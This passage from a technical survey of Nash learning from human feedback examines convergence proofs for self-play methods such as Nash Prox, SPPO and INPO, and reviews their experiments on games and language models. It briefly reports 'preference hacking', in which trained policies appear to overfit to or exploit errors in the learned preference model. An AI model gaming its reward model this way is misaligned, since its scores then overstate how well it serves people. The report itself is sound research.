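Halving ε therefore takes four times as many comparisons with one prompt, but 16 times as many under the Fisher conditions. Clipping accounts for the difference. The reference policy may give some responses tiny probabilities on some prompts, and the basic assumption limits only the average of log²(1/π_min), where π_min is the smallest response probability for a prompt. The clipping level M must then grow as 1/√ε to keep the clipping bias small, so the noise variance grows as 1/ε and the number of updates rises from 1/ε to 1/ε². If the average of 1/π_min is also finite, a logarithmic clipping level is enough, and the faster rates also hold for many prompts.

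Tiapkin and colleagues state the final accuracy as ε + ε_PL both for tabular softmax and under the Fisher conditions, but their constants make ε_PL zero for tabular softmax. Under the Fisher conditions, the error floor at 95% confidence is about 48ε_bias/β.

### How large β has to be

The condition βm ≥ G² is much more restrictive than it appears from the rates. With three responses and a uniform reference policy, the published constants require β to be at least about 13. By Hoeffding's lemma, the reference policy's regularised exploitability is at most 1/(8β), which at β = 13 is below 0.01 before any training. The odds between two responses at equilibrium then differ from their reference values by at most 8%, so there is almost nothing to learn.

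The Fisher version requires β ≥ √2 M_g²/m_F. If the policy has d weights, its Fisher matrix has d eigenvalues, each at least m_F, which sum to at most M_g². So M_g²/m_F is at least d, and β must be at least √2·d. With only 100 weights, β must exceed 141, and at that value the reference policy's exploitability is already below 0.001.

For the self-play policy gradient alone, the theorem therefore applies only when the reference policy is close to the regularised equilibrium. Raising β to satisfy the condition would make the problem easy, but it would also change the equilibrium being sought.

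### The proximal-point outer loop

The proximal-point method strengthens the penalty without changing the equilibrium. In outer round k, the learner solves a game that penalises each player by β times the divergence from the original reference policy plus α times the divergence from the previous round's policy πₖ. The solution becomes πₖ₊₁. If πₖ is already the equilibrium of the original regularised game, the α penalty does not change the solution, so that equilibrium is a fixed point for every α. COMAL instead replaces the reference policy each round to reach the unregularised equilibrium.

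The two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty of strength λ = α + β for divergence from

π̃ₖ(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/λ) πₖ(y)^(α/λ)

Each inner problem is therefore an ordinary regularised game, and its stability condition applies to λ instead of β. A developer can keep β = 0.1 and make α large enough to satisfy the condition. If the learner solves every inner game exactly, each outer round multiplies the divergence KL(π*_β, πₖ) by at most α/(α + β).

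Exact solutions aren't available, so Tiapkin and colleagues allow an error in each round. At an exact solution, the gradient with respect to the response probabilities is the same for every response to a prompt. They measure the error r by how much the gradient varies between responses, squared and averaged over prompts. The guarantee becomes

KL(π*_β, πₖ) ≤ (1 + β/(2α))^(−k) KL(π*_β, π_ref) + 2r/β²

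An additional compatibility condition ensures that r is small whenever the self-play policy gradient reaches low exploitability in the inner game. The combined algorithm, PP-SPG, then has the same rates in ε as those in the table above, for any β up to 1, with no lower limit.

The large penalty instead increases the computation required. With three responses, near-uniform anchors and β = 0.1, α has to be about 13. Reducing the first term of the bound by a factor of 500 then takes about 1,600 outer rounds. Within a round, the published constants imply about 37,000 exact gradient updates for each thousandfold reduction in inner exploitability. The inner solutions must also be very accurate, because the bound on final exploitability includes r multiplied by about 7,800. As the theorem states, the number of outer rounds is constant up to logarithms as ε shrinks, but that constant grows in proportion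 to α/β.

### Nash Prox's loss

Nash Prox is the practical version of PP-SPG. It trains an online policy π_θ and keeps a slowly changing copy, π_target, in place of πₖ. For two policies π and ρ, write

h(π, ρ) = log(π(y)/π(y')) − log(ρ(y)/ρ(y'))

For each pair sampled from the online policy, the loss is

[(β/λ) h(π_θ, π_ref) + (α/λ) h(π_θ, π_target) − (p − 1/2)/λ]²

The only change from Online IPO is the additional penalty towards the target policy. The learner needs log-probabilities from the reference and target models but does not have to sample from a geometric mixture of them, which is a slow step in Nash-MD.

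The formula is identical to the INPO loss if η = 1/λ and the target policy is INPO's current policy πₜ. However, INPO samples pairs from πₜ, which gives a mirror-descent step, while Nash Prox samples them from the policy it is training, which gives a proximal-point step.

In PP-SPG, the learner freezes the target for a whole inner loop and then replaces it. Nash Prox moves the target's weights a fraction κ of the way towards the online weights after every update, so about 1/κ updates correspond to one outer round. Tiapkin and colleagues found that reducing κ over time helped, using κₜ = 1/(ct + 1) for a constant c. They report better results with Nash Prox than with Online IPO, but their theorems cover the version with a frozen target, not this moving average.

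### The conditions applied to a language model

A language model's Fisher matrix has eigenvalues that are exactly zero, so m_F can't be positive. For example, doubling the weights entering a rectified linear unit and halving those leaving it doesn't change the function the network computes, so the scores have no component along the direction of this rescaling, for any response. Even a tabular softmax policy has such a direction, because adding the same number to every θ leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the tabular case needs a separate proof.

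The low-rank adapters (LoRA) that Tiapkin and colleagues train in their language-model experiments have the same problem. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix, and many pairs of thin matrices have the same product. At rank 16, the adapter's parameters can move in 256 independent directions per adapted matrix without changing the policy.

The Fisher matrix is usually degenerate for deep networks. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) draws on Sumio Watanabe's work in statistical learning theory to describe many-layered networks as strictly singular, and shows that their Fisher matrix is degenerate. According to *Dead Directions* (2026), the matrix of an overparameterised network loses rank along the set of weights that fit the data exactly. Tiapkin and colleagues cite work showing that some neural policies satisfy the Fisher condition, but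 this result doesn't extend to networks with the symmetries above.

A revised proof might handle eigenvalues that are exactly zero. The policy gradient is a combination of scores, so it has no component in any direction where every score's component is zero, and the smallest non-zero eigenvalue could replace m_F. Small positive eigenvalues would still be a problem. For wide networks with random weights, *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the average eigenvalue shrinks in inverse proportion to the width while the largest grows in proportion to it. At a width of 4,096, the largest is about 17 million times the average, ignoring constants. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019) also finds that most eigenvalues are close to zero and a few are very large. These results describe untrained networks, so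 they are only a rough guide to a fine-tuned language model.

The sum-of-eigenvalues argument doesn't depend on those details, and it implies that λ must be at least √2 r if r eigenvalues are non-zero. With a million non-zero eigenvalues and β = 0.1, PP-SPG would need about 180 million outer rounds to reduce its initial error term by a factor of 500. But compatibility improves when a policy has more independent ways to change, because it can approximate the desired update more closely. A larger network may therefore lower the error floor while making the stability condition harder to meet.

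Other conditions also fit language models poorly. Scores must have bounded length for all prompts, responses and weights. But if a network multiplies two weights together, the derivative with respect to one is proportional to the other, and that other weight can be arbitrarily large. Compatibility depends on the worst possible response, even if it is a string of random characters that the model would never produce.

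The smoothness constant and the faster clipping rule both depend on the smallest response probability, π_min, through its logarithm. Suppose the reference policy gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of 10^−6. The whole response then has probability 10^−1200, whose natural logarithm is about −2,763. This makes the smoothness constant large but not absurdly so. At β = 0.1, the clipping rule sets M above 550, compared with a contribution of only 1/2 from the judge's decision, so the guaranteed noise level is high but finite.

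The PL constant for tabular softmax depends on the response probabilities. If the correction uses the reference policy as its baseline, the stability condition requires a penalty of at least 10^2400. The proximal-point loop can supply that penalty while keeping β small, but the number of outer rounds grows by the same factor. The correction would also have to examine every possible response after each update. Sharing weights between responses could avoid the dependence on response probabilities in practice, but the theorem can capture that benefit only under the Fisher conditions.

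### Other analyses of neural policies

Gaur and colleagues prove global convergence for neural policies, but for reward-based RLHF under the Bradley–Terry model. They replace convexity with "weak gradient domination", which relates the size of the gradient to the remaining error, and need about ε^(−7/2) samples. In their setting, a policy optimises a learned reward, whereas in the Nash setting two policies compete under general preferences.

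Without such a condition, proofs usually show only that the algorithm reaches a stationary policy, where the gradient is small. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives this kind of guarantee for cooperating agents. In a preference game, such a guarantee would give little information about exploitability, as the two-response example shows.

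Neural-tangent analysis can also provide guarantees. Training barely changes the individual weights of an extremely wide network, so the output is almost a linear function of them. *Matryoshka Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) uses this approximation to prove global convergence for a single agent. *On Reward-Free RL with Kernel and Neural Function Approximations* (2021) applies wide two-layer networks to both single-agent tasks and Markov games. This makes it the closest two-player analogue, but it doesn't study learning from preferences.

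As of October 2026, no neural-tangent or overparameterised analysis of a preference game appears to have been published. Koriyama and Liang's last-iterate theorem covers an algorithm that updates response probabilities directly rather than network weights. In their 2026 overview, Zeng and colleagues formulate Nash learning with a parameterised policy, but they describe designing an algorithm for it as delicate.

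Self-play is also harder to analyse than training on a fixed dataset, the easiest setting for wide networks. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) notes that infinitely wide networks have smooth, strongly convex training behaviour when the dataset is held constant. In self-play, each update changes both the responses that judges compare and the opponent they have to beat.

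## Experiments in which the true preferences are known

The proofs for neural policies assume conditions that language models don't meet, so researchers largely have to rely on experiments to find out whether these algorithms still reach equilibrium with a network. This is easiest when they program the preferences themselves, because they can then compute exploitability exactly.

For a single prompt, one of the strongest opponents in the original game always gives the same response. Exploitability is therefore the highest win rate of any single response against the policy, minus 1/2. In the KL-regularised game, substituting the exact best reply gives

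β log Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/β) + β KL(π, π_ref) − 1/2

With 100 responses, either formula needs only 100 win rates. If there are many prompts, the experimenter averages over a sample of them.

Plotting this number during training tests the theory directly. Linear convergence appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, while a method that solves a different game levels off above zero. These experiments can also reveal instability and rank methods on the same game. They can't show how models with billions of parameters behave, or how a method performs with human judges, whose preferences can't be listed in a table.

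### Tabular policies with exact win rates

Zhou and colleagues ran EGPO on single-prompt games at several values of β and plotted the duality gap of the regularised game. With exact win rates and a tabular policy, the gap followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as EGPO's theorem predicts. Every method used the same step size, and EGPO's advantage over the other methods was largest at β = 0.01. At larger β, ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game did about as well. This fits the proofs, in which the largest step size that guarantees a linear rate shrinks as β shrinks for mirror descent but hardly depends on β for EGPO.

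Some of the other methods failed even in this setting, which had no sampling noise or neural network. Nash-MD levelled off at a larger gap, as expected with a fixed step size. Its policy-gradient version, Nash-MD-PG, converged only when β was large, and one of two versions of Online IPO never achieved a linear convergence rate.

Tiapkin and colleagues tested a harder case, rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.01. Response y₁ always beats y₂, y₂ always beats y₃, and y₃ always beats y₁. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 11/18, 1/3 and 1/18, so its exploitability in the original game is 0.139. They ran Online IPO, EGPO and Nash Prox with exact gradients and again with sampled ones, using step sizes that shrank as 1/√t. EGPO and Nash Prox were more stable than Online IPO. EGPO's look-ahead worked well early in training, but Nash Prox did better later.

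A calculation near the equilibrium helps explain Online IPO's difficulty. With very small steps and β = 0.01, its policy circles the equilibrium, and each circuit removes only about 20% of the remaining error. If Nash Prox's penalty towards its target policy is ten times β, each circuit removes about 91% of the distance to the current inner solution, but the inner solution must still move towards the equilibrium.

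Exploitability sometimes rose during training for all three methods. A policy can still converge when this happens, although Tiapkin and colleagues suggest that such behaviour makes last-iterate convergence unachievable at small β. For example, a policy that plays the three responses 42%, 25% and 33% of the time is as far from the uniform policy as one that plays them 25%, 42% and 33% of the time. Yet the strongest opponent in the original game beats the first policy 58.5% of the time and the second only 54.5%. A policy that spirals steadily towards the uniform policy can therefore become more exploitable during part of each turn of the spiral.

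### Reaching the equilibrium of a different game

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues compared COMAL with earlier methods on a three-response game they designed, and report that only COMAL's final policy reached the equilibrium of the original game. The last iterates of iterative IPO and SPPO diverge, while Nash-MD and INPO solve the regularised game.

This result therefore partly reflects the methods' different targets. How much the difference matters depends on β and the reference policy. In the rock-paper-scissors game above, the regularised equilibrium at β = 0.01 plays the responses about 35%, 32% and 34% of the time, and its exploitability in the original game is only 0.014. At β = 0.1, the equilibrium's exploitability is about 0.14, the same as the reference policy's, so a method could converge to it exactly and leave the policy as exploitable as it was before training.

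Chen and colleagues tested optimistic multiplicative weights, which has no KL penalty, on random games with ten responses for tabular policies and 100 for neural ones. They built most of these games so that one or more chosen policies tie with every response, which guarantees the full-support equilibrium their theorem assumes. In every tabular game, the method's duality gap in the unregularised game fell linearly. Methods with a KL penalty of weight β = 0.001 levelled off at a gap that depends on β. At this β, with ten responses and a uniform reference policy, the regularised equilibrium can have a duality gap of up to 0.0046.

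These games favour the method because they mostly satisfy a condition that fails whenever judges consistently reject some responses. The tuned learning rate of 9 also corresponds to a step size of 3.6 in the theorem's units, but the theorem is proved only for step sizes below 1. The linear convergence in these runs is therefore evidence about the algorithm, but does not directly test the proved rate.

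SPPO, magnetic preference optimization and ONPO all failed to converge in these games, even after an extensive hyperparameter search. Each finds its next policy by minimising an inner loss, for which Chen and colleagues allowed at most ten gradient steps. ONPO's exact update is the same as that of optimistic multiplicative weights. The algorithm converged linearly when they computed this update directly, but failed when they approximated it with a few gradient steps.

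Chen and colleagues acknowledge that too few inner steps may be the cause. They didn't want to allow more because these methods already took 3 to 10 times as long as the single-step ones. Their result is a reason to be wary of solving the inner problems poorly, but it is little evidence about methods that solve each one well.

### A neural policy with many prompts

The most detailed test with a network is a contextual bandit, a game in which the preferences change with the prompt. Tiapkin and colleagues use 100 responses, and each prompt x is a 2 × 2 matrix Θ_x of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Two fixed random matrices, U and V, give each response two numbers each. The preferences are

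P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(A(y, y') − A(y', y)), where A = UΘ_xVᵀ

These preferences have low rank, because four numbers per response determine all 4,950 win rates for a given prompt. They have the same form as the bilinear model of Lee and colleagues, except that the matrix changes with the prompt. No Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce them. Many are also lopsided. The log-odds have a standard deviation of about 2.8, and log-odds of 2.8 correspond to a win rate of 94%.

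The policy is a three-layer network with 128 hidden units that takes the four entries of Θ_x as input and outputs a probability for each response. The reference policy is uniform and β is 0.01, so the KL penalty cannot exceed 0.046 and the regularised game is close to the original. Tiapkin and colleagues chose each baseline's learning rate from five values and averaged the results over 25 random seeds.

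Nash Prox reached the lowest regularised exploitability. Online IPO, Nash-MD and EGPO did worse, and their exploitability rose and fell during training. Online DPO diverged, which is less surprising because it isn't designed to solve a preference game. Tiapkin and colleagues present these results as learning curves without a table of final values, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the exact size of Nash Prox's lead.

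EGPO is the clearest example of a method that converges linearly with a tabular policy but not with a neural network. Its gap shrank at a linear rate in the exact tabular games of Zhou and colleagues, but Tiapkin and colleagues found that its two-step update was not enough to stabilise the network's training in this experiment. One possible reason is that updating a network on one prompt also changes its answers to others.

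But the network may not be the only cause, since the two experiments also differ in their games and training procedures. Chen and colleagues also included EGPO in their neural games, and they describe only the three methods with inner losses as failing to converge. Their network had ten hidden units per layer and received random noise as input because there was only one prompt. It therefore didn't have to learn different equilibria for different prompts, which may have made the problem easier.

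Optimistic multiplicative weights also did better than the baselines in those neural games. But Chen and colleagues claim linear convergence only for the tabular games, and they note that the measured duality gap was noisy. They did not have the resources to test the method on a language model.

### What Nash Prox's success does and doesn't confirm

Nash Prox performed well with a total penalty more than 100 times smaller than the theorem requires, which suggests that the proved stability condition on β is far stricter than necessary. Its penalty towards the target policy is ten times β, so the total penalty is 0.11. For a softmax policy with only three responses, the published constants require about 13. These settings cast doubt on Tiapkin and colleagues' description of the baselines' uneven progress as a direct demonstration that the condition is necessary.

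The version that performed best also differs from the one in the theorem, which replaces the target policy only after each inner loop. Tiapkin and colleagues tried replacing it every 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, and Nash Prox's gradual updates gave lower exploitability.

Shrinking these updates over time, with κₜ = 1/(0.3t + 1), matched the best fixed value of κ and was less sensitive to tuning. The experiment supports the general idea of a slowly moving target but doesn't test the proven rate.

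### Control tasks with several kinds of preference

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on continuous-control tasks, in which a policy repeatedly chooses numerical actions. A programmed judge compared complete attempts at the task. They used iterative reward modelling, which repeats the standard pipeline, as the baseline.

| Preferences | How the judge compares attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive | By a known reward | SPO needed fewer samples than reward modelling |
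| Noisy | By a known reward, with some judgements flipped | Similar learning, but SPO trained no reward model |
| Non-Markovian | By the reward in the first three-quarters of an attempt, with a limit on the reward in the last quarter | SPO learned the task |
| Intransitive | By combining the preferences of several sub-populations | SPO consistently found the minimax winner, while reward modelling always ended with a deterministic policy |

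Non-Markovian preferences depend on the history of an attempt, so a reward for each separate state and action can't express them. SPO handled them even though its policy took only the current state as input.

Noise makes learning harder but doesn't change the equilibrium if the judge flips every comparison with the same probability. At a flip rate of 20%, an attempt that would otherwise always win wins 80% of the time. All the margins shrink by the same factor, so the same policy remains unbeaten. The experiment therefore tests how well each method learns from unreliable judgements. The paper's introduction lists noisy preferences among the settings in which SPO is more efficient, but according to the results caption, the two methods learn only comparably.

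Only the intransitive experiment compares the learned policy with the equilibrium. The other three measure how well the policy achieves a known objective, but a high reward doesn't guarantee low exploitability. Suppose the best policy always scores 100, another always scores 99, and the judge always prefers the higher score. The second policy gets 99% of the maximum reward but loses every comparison with the first, so its exploitability is 0.5, the highest possible value.

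## The methods' own experiments on language models

Researchers can't compute a language model's exploitability exactly because the model can give too many different responses. Instead, they train several models, have an LLM judge compare their responses, and report win rates, which don't measure exploitability directly. Game-based methods usually beat the reward-based methods trained alongside them in these tests, but some of the margins are small.

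### Nash-MD on summaries

In an experiment first circulated in 2023, Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Every policy started from the same fine-tuned T5X-L model, which is small by current standards. A preference model with 3 billion parameters, fitted to 92,820 human comparisons, provided the training preferences. The baseline was standard RLHF with a reward model of the same size, fitted to the same data. PaLM 2 Large, a much larger Google model, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for every pair of policies. The 95% margin of error is at most 2.3 percentage points.

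The language-model version of Nash-MD trains the policy against an opponent set by a mixture weight. At 0 the policy plays against itself, and at 1 it plays against the initial model and so learns a best response to it. Between 0 and 1, the opponent is a geometric mixture of the two. The last column of the table gives the highest win rate that any of the other 13 models achieved against the policy.

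| Policy | Mixture weight | Wins against initial model | Wins against RLHF | Strongest rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0 | 98.3% | 48.9% | 59.2% |
| Nash-MD | 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 47.0% |
| Nash-MD | 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 57.5% |
| Nash-MD | 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 53.0% |
| Nash-MD | 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Nash-MD | 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 76.2% |
| Best response | 1 | 94.3% | 14.8% | 85.2% |
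| RLHF | none | 99.0% | – | 59.8% |

Munos and colleagues caution that they weren't trying to show that one approach is better. The two pipelines depend on different learned models, whose quality also affects the result, and all the game-based methods shared one set of hyperparameters. The win rates against RLHF rise and fall as the mixture weight increases. The margin of error covers the choice of summaries but not differences between training runs, so part of the lead at a weight of 0.125 may be due to chance.

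The lead over RLHF also depends on which model judges the responses. Under the preference model used in training, the policy with weight 0.125 beat RLHF 76.9% of the time, and self-play beat RLHF 74.1% of the time. PaLM 2 rated self-play and RLHF about equal. Some of this drop is expected because the RLHF baseline never trained on that preference model, and its win rates also include the KL penalties.

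The best-response policy was trained to beat only the initial model, yet it beat that model less often than any other trained policy did. Munos and colleagues suggest that it overfitted to the preference model, which they call "preference hacking". Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because the policy also came last against the initial model according to the training preference model, at 93.3%, where an exact best response would by definition have come first. Training may have stalled because a policy that already wins more than 90% of its comparisons gets almost the same reward for every response.

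Munos and colleagues also tested Nash-EMA, in which the opponent's weights are a moving average of the policy's past weights. This average stands in for the mixture of past policies that the average-iterate theorems cover, and it takes fewer computing resources. With the slower of two averages, the averaged network beat the final one 65.9% of the time, but with the faster average it won 48.0%. Both averaged networks lost to Nash-MD with weight 0.125. Munos and colleagues suspect that averaging weights approximates the mixture poorly in this setting.

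### Win rates as a lower bound on exploitability

A test includes only some of the possible opponents, so it gives only a lower bound on exploitability. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the RLHF baseline's exploitability is at least 0.098. No tested model beat Nash-MD with weight 0.125, so its lower bound is zero, but an untested opponent might beat it easily.

The more exploitable policy can even score higher against a fixed opponent. Suppose preferences form the two-to-one cycle and a benchmark's only opponent always answers y₃. A policy that always answers y₁ wins 67% of the time, while the equilibrium policy wins 50%. But y₂ beats y₁ 67% of the time, so the first policy's exploitability is 0.167, while the equilibrium policy's is zero.

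The summarization results are a milder example. The RLHF baseline had the highest win rate against the initial model, 99.0%, so a ranking based only on that opponent would put it first. But it lost to Nash-MD with weight 0.125 in direct comparisons. This can happen without cyclic preferences, because one policy can avoid bad summaries more reliably than another but produce fewer excellent ones.

### SPPO on AlpacaEval

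By 2024, most researchers were comparing these methods on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 general instructions. GPT-4 Turbo judges the tested model's response to each instruction against its own. LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, so researchers usually report a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the tested model would win if both responses were equally long. The estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to the judge's choices.

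Wu and colleagues used SPPO to fine-tune Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on about 60,000 prompts over three rounds. For each prompt, the current model generated five responses, and PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, compared them. Training used the responses with the highest and lowest PairRM scores. The baselines were iterative versions of DPO and IPO trained under the same conditions.

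The table gives the length-controlled win rates, with the average response length in characters in brackets.

| Round | SPPO | Iterative DPO | Iterative IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.1% (1,676) | 17.1% (1,676) | 17.1% (1,676) |
| 1 | 24.8% (1,855) | 23.8% (1,723) | 23.8% (1,693) |
| 2 | 26.9% (2,019) | 24.2% (2,028) | 21.1% (2,660) |
| 3 | 28.5% (2,163) | 22.3% (2,189) | 20.1% (2,760) |

SPPO was the only method that improved in every round. Its final responses were about as long as DPO's, so length doesn't explain its lead over DPO. Starting from the stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO raised the win rate from 22.9% to 38.8%.

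The size of SPPO's advantage is less certain. The company Snorkel had already published a model trained from the same starting point with three rounds of DPO, which scored 26.4%. SPPO leads that model by only 2.1 points, less than the 4.1-point gap between the two DPO models. As a rough guide, a win rate near 30% over 805 independent verdicts has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points.

The theory behind SPPO requires accurate win rates, but the final score fell only from 28.5% to 28.3% when Wu and colleagues estimated each win rate from two responses instead of five.

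The SPPO experiments also compared the trained models using PairRM as the judge. This test is closer to the theory because PairRM's preferences define the game that SPPO was trained to solve. Each method's newer versions beat its older ones, as DNO's monotone-improvement result predicts for exact updates. But the final IPO model beat the final SPPO model, so SPPO hadn't reached equilibrium in this game.

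Wu and colleagues attribute IPO's win to PairRM's preference for long responses. If they are right, a policy closer to PairRM's equilibrium might also write longer responses and score lower with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. A higher AlpacaEval score therefore doesn't show that a policy is closer to equilibrium under the preferences used in training.

### INPO and the source of its gains

INPO achieves a larger lead over DPO. The experiments in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* start from a fine-tuned model based on Llama-3-8B and also last three rounds. For each prompt, the current model writes eight responses, and a knockout tournament selects the best and worst with 11 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. In the later version of the paper, INPO reaches a length-controlled win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, up from 16.0% for the starting model. SPPO scores 32.8%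 in the same setting.

Under the length-adjusted preferences, GPT-4 Turbo's responses still beat INPO's 57.4% of the time, so INPO's exploitability is at least 0.074. The corresponding lower bound for the starting model is 0.34. Training lowered the bound, but exploitability may have changed by a different amount, since the strongest opponent could be very different from GPT-4 Turbo.

The experiments also help show how much of the improvement comes from modelling general preferences, because the researchers ran each method once with a Bradley–Terry reward model and once with a preference model.

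| Training method | Reward model as judge | Preference model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 28.3% | 28.5% |
| INPO | 37.6% | 42.6% |

With the reward model as judge, INPO still beats DPO by 9.3 points. Cyclic preferences can't explain that part of the gain, because a reward model can't represent them. Replacing the reward model with the preference model adds 0.2 points for DPO and 5.0 for INPO. Those 5 points could come from modelling preferences that a single score can't represent, but the preference model may also predict transitive judgements more accurately.

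INPO also led on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems on which GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one from an older GPT-4 model. With the preference model, INPO won 37.8% of the time, compared with 29.6% for DPO and 29.2% for SPPO. SPPO had outperformed DPO on AlpacaEval but scored slightly lower here.

The gains were smaller on six academic benchmarks, which don't depend on an LLM judge's preferences in the same way. INPO averaged 60.0, DPO 58.8 and the starting model 55.5. Almost all of INPO's lead over DPO came from tests of instruction following and truthfulness. INPO scored slightly lower than DPO on school mathematics and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

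### Regularised self-play

SPPO has no explicit penalty for moving away from the initial model. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) added one to SPPO's loss and otherwise followed the same experimental setup. They report length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for three base models.

| Base model | SPPO | RSPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 35.4% | 6.9 points |
| Llama-8B | 38.8% | 43.7% | 4.9 points |
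| Gemma | 50.5% | 51.8% | 1.3 points |

The results depended on the kind of penalty. The usual KL penalty, or reverse KL divergence, is large when the policy often gives responses that were rare in the reference model. The forward KL divergence averages over the reference model's responses, so it is large when the policy stops giving responses that were common in that model. Tang and colleagues found that a stronger forward penalty shortened responses, while a reverse penalty raised the win rate measured without length control. A combination of the two worked best for Mistral-7B.

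Removing the KL penalty from INPO also lowered its AlpacaEval score, from 42.6% to 41.6% with the preference model and from 37.6% to 35.4% with the reward model.

These results fit poorly with the idea that getting closer to the original equilibrium improves a model, because a penalty moves the solution away from that equilibrium yet raised the scores in both studies. Tang and colleagues argue that PairRM may be inaccurate for responses unlike those of the reference model, so that a policy trained without the penalty learns to exploit PairRM's errors. A simpler possibility is that the penalty makes a short training run more stable, since three rounds probably aren't enough to approach the equilibrium with or without the penalty.

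### Exploration and Nash Prox

DENPO, the practical version of ENPO, searches for useful responses that ordinary self-play would rarely sample. Nan and colleagues trained it from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and report consistent improvements over reward-based and game-based baselines on several benchmarks, using the same amount of compute. The result supports adding exploration, but it doesn't test the proof that INPO can need exponentially many comparisons, because INPO learns from its own samples on these benchmarks.

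The Nash Prox experiments compare training methods most directly. Tiapkin and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3-4B, then trained low-rank adapters with Nash Prox, Online IPO or Online DPO. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model judged pairs of responses during training. For evaluation, they used a separate 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and held-out prompts.

| Policy | Against fine-tuned start | Against Online DPO | Against Online IPO |
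|---|---|---|---|
| Nash Prox | 94.3% | 53.4% | 56.3% |
| Online DPO | 93.3% | – | 52.8% |
| Online IPO | 93.6% | 47.2% | – |

The 99.9% confidence intervals for the comparisons between trained models are about ±1.7 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain Nash Prox's two wins. Its advantage over Online IPO is evidence that its extra penalty, which pulls it towards the target policy, helps. All three methods beat the starting model more than 93% of the time, which again shows that win rates against a weak opponent do little to distinguish strong policies.

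Online DPO beats Online IPO here, although it did worse in the contextual bandit. This may be because a single score describes the Gemma judge's preferences fairly well, unlike those in the bandit, so relying on the Bradley–Terry model does little harm. The two experiments also differ in their networks, training lengths and tuning, so the reversal isn't conclusive.

Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of the language-model experiment because they estimated that each would need about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration. Sampling from the geometric mixture slows Nash-MD, and EGPO's existing code loses time repeatedly moving the optimiser's data in and out of GPU memory. Nash Prox beat both in the contextual bandit, but the language-model experiment doesn't show whether it also produces better language models than they do.

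### Evidence of cycles

The case for a preference game is strongest when preferences cycle among the best responses. PairRM can represent such cycles because it scores pairs of responses and nothing forces those scores to be consistent, but it doesn't necessarily produce them often.

The summary experiment offers some indirect evidence about cycles in preferences. With PaLM 2 as the judge, RLHF beat self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat one of the Nash-EMA policies 51.2% of the time, and that policy beat RLHF 51.0% of the time. These results form a cycle, but every margin is within the sampling error. The only cycles in the table are among these three models and Nash-MD with weight 0.5, and every win rate between two of these four models is within 1.2 points of 50%. The other results fit a single ranking, with Nash-MD at weight 0.125 in first place.

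A comparison between policies averages over many summaries and prompts, so cycles between individual summaries could still exist. The accuracy of the learned models is more informative about such cycles. On human comparisons kept out of training, Munos and colleagues' preference model agreed with the human choice about 78% of the time, and the reward model about 76%.

The two-point difference could arise if about 18% of the test comparisons belonged to two-to-one cycles, or with no cycles at all if the preference model fitted the data better. In a two-to-one cycle, a perfect preference model agrees with a randomly chosen judge 66.7% of the time, while the best possible set of scores gets one of the three pairs wrong and agrees only 55.6% of the time. The test set contained only comparisons with high-confidence ratings, which may have excluded many close calls.

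Training language models on preferences known to be cyclic would directly test whether a method learns the right mixture when there is no Condorcet winner. The preferences in the single-word colour experiment with Gemma 2 2B were known, but they had a Condorcet winner, so the experiment didn't test this.

### Adversaries and human judges

The most informative opponent would be trained specifically to beat the finished policy. Munos and colleagues trained a best-response policy, but against the initial model. It won 94.3% of its comparisons with that model, which puts the model's exploitability at 0.443 or more. The RLHF baseline won 99.0% against the same model, which raises the lower bound to 0.490. A poorly trained adversary therefore makes its target look less exploitable than it is. DENPO also uses an adversarial policy, but to choose responses for training, so its benchmark gains don't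 measure how well the final policy withstands attack.

Evaluators could also build a strong opponent without any training, by drawing several responses from the policy under test and submitting the one that the judge ranks highest. If the judge ranks all responses without ties and always picks the higher one, the best of 16 responses beats a fresh response 16 times in 17 (94%), so the policy's exploitability would be at least 0.44. A judge with less decisive preferences would give a lower figure. At an exact equilibrium of the original game, the opponent couldn't win more than half the time.

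Wu and colleagues applied the same selection method to the final SPPO model, using PairRM to choose the best of 16 responses. This raised the model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 28.5% to 32.1%. They take this as evidence that SPPO hadn't over-optimised against PairRM. It also suggests that the policy could still improve, because some of its responses were better than its typical one. Comparing the selected responses directly with newly sampled ones would give a lower bound on the policy's exploitability.

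The main comparisons for Nash-MD, SPPO, INPO and Nash Prox used LLM judges. Munos and colleagues describe human judgements as the ideal and PaLM 2 as a proxy, and Wu and colleagues chose GPT-4 because human evaluation is hard to scale and reproduce. Human choices shaped the training in some cases, through the summary comparisons and the datasets used to train PairRM. But a win rate from an LLM judge is evidence of what people prefer only to the extent that the judge agrees with people about the trained models' responses.

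## Where the trained pipelines differ from the proved algorithms

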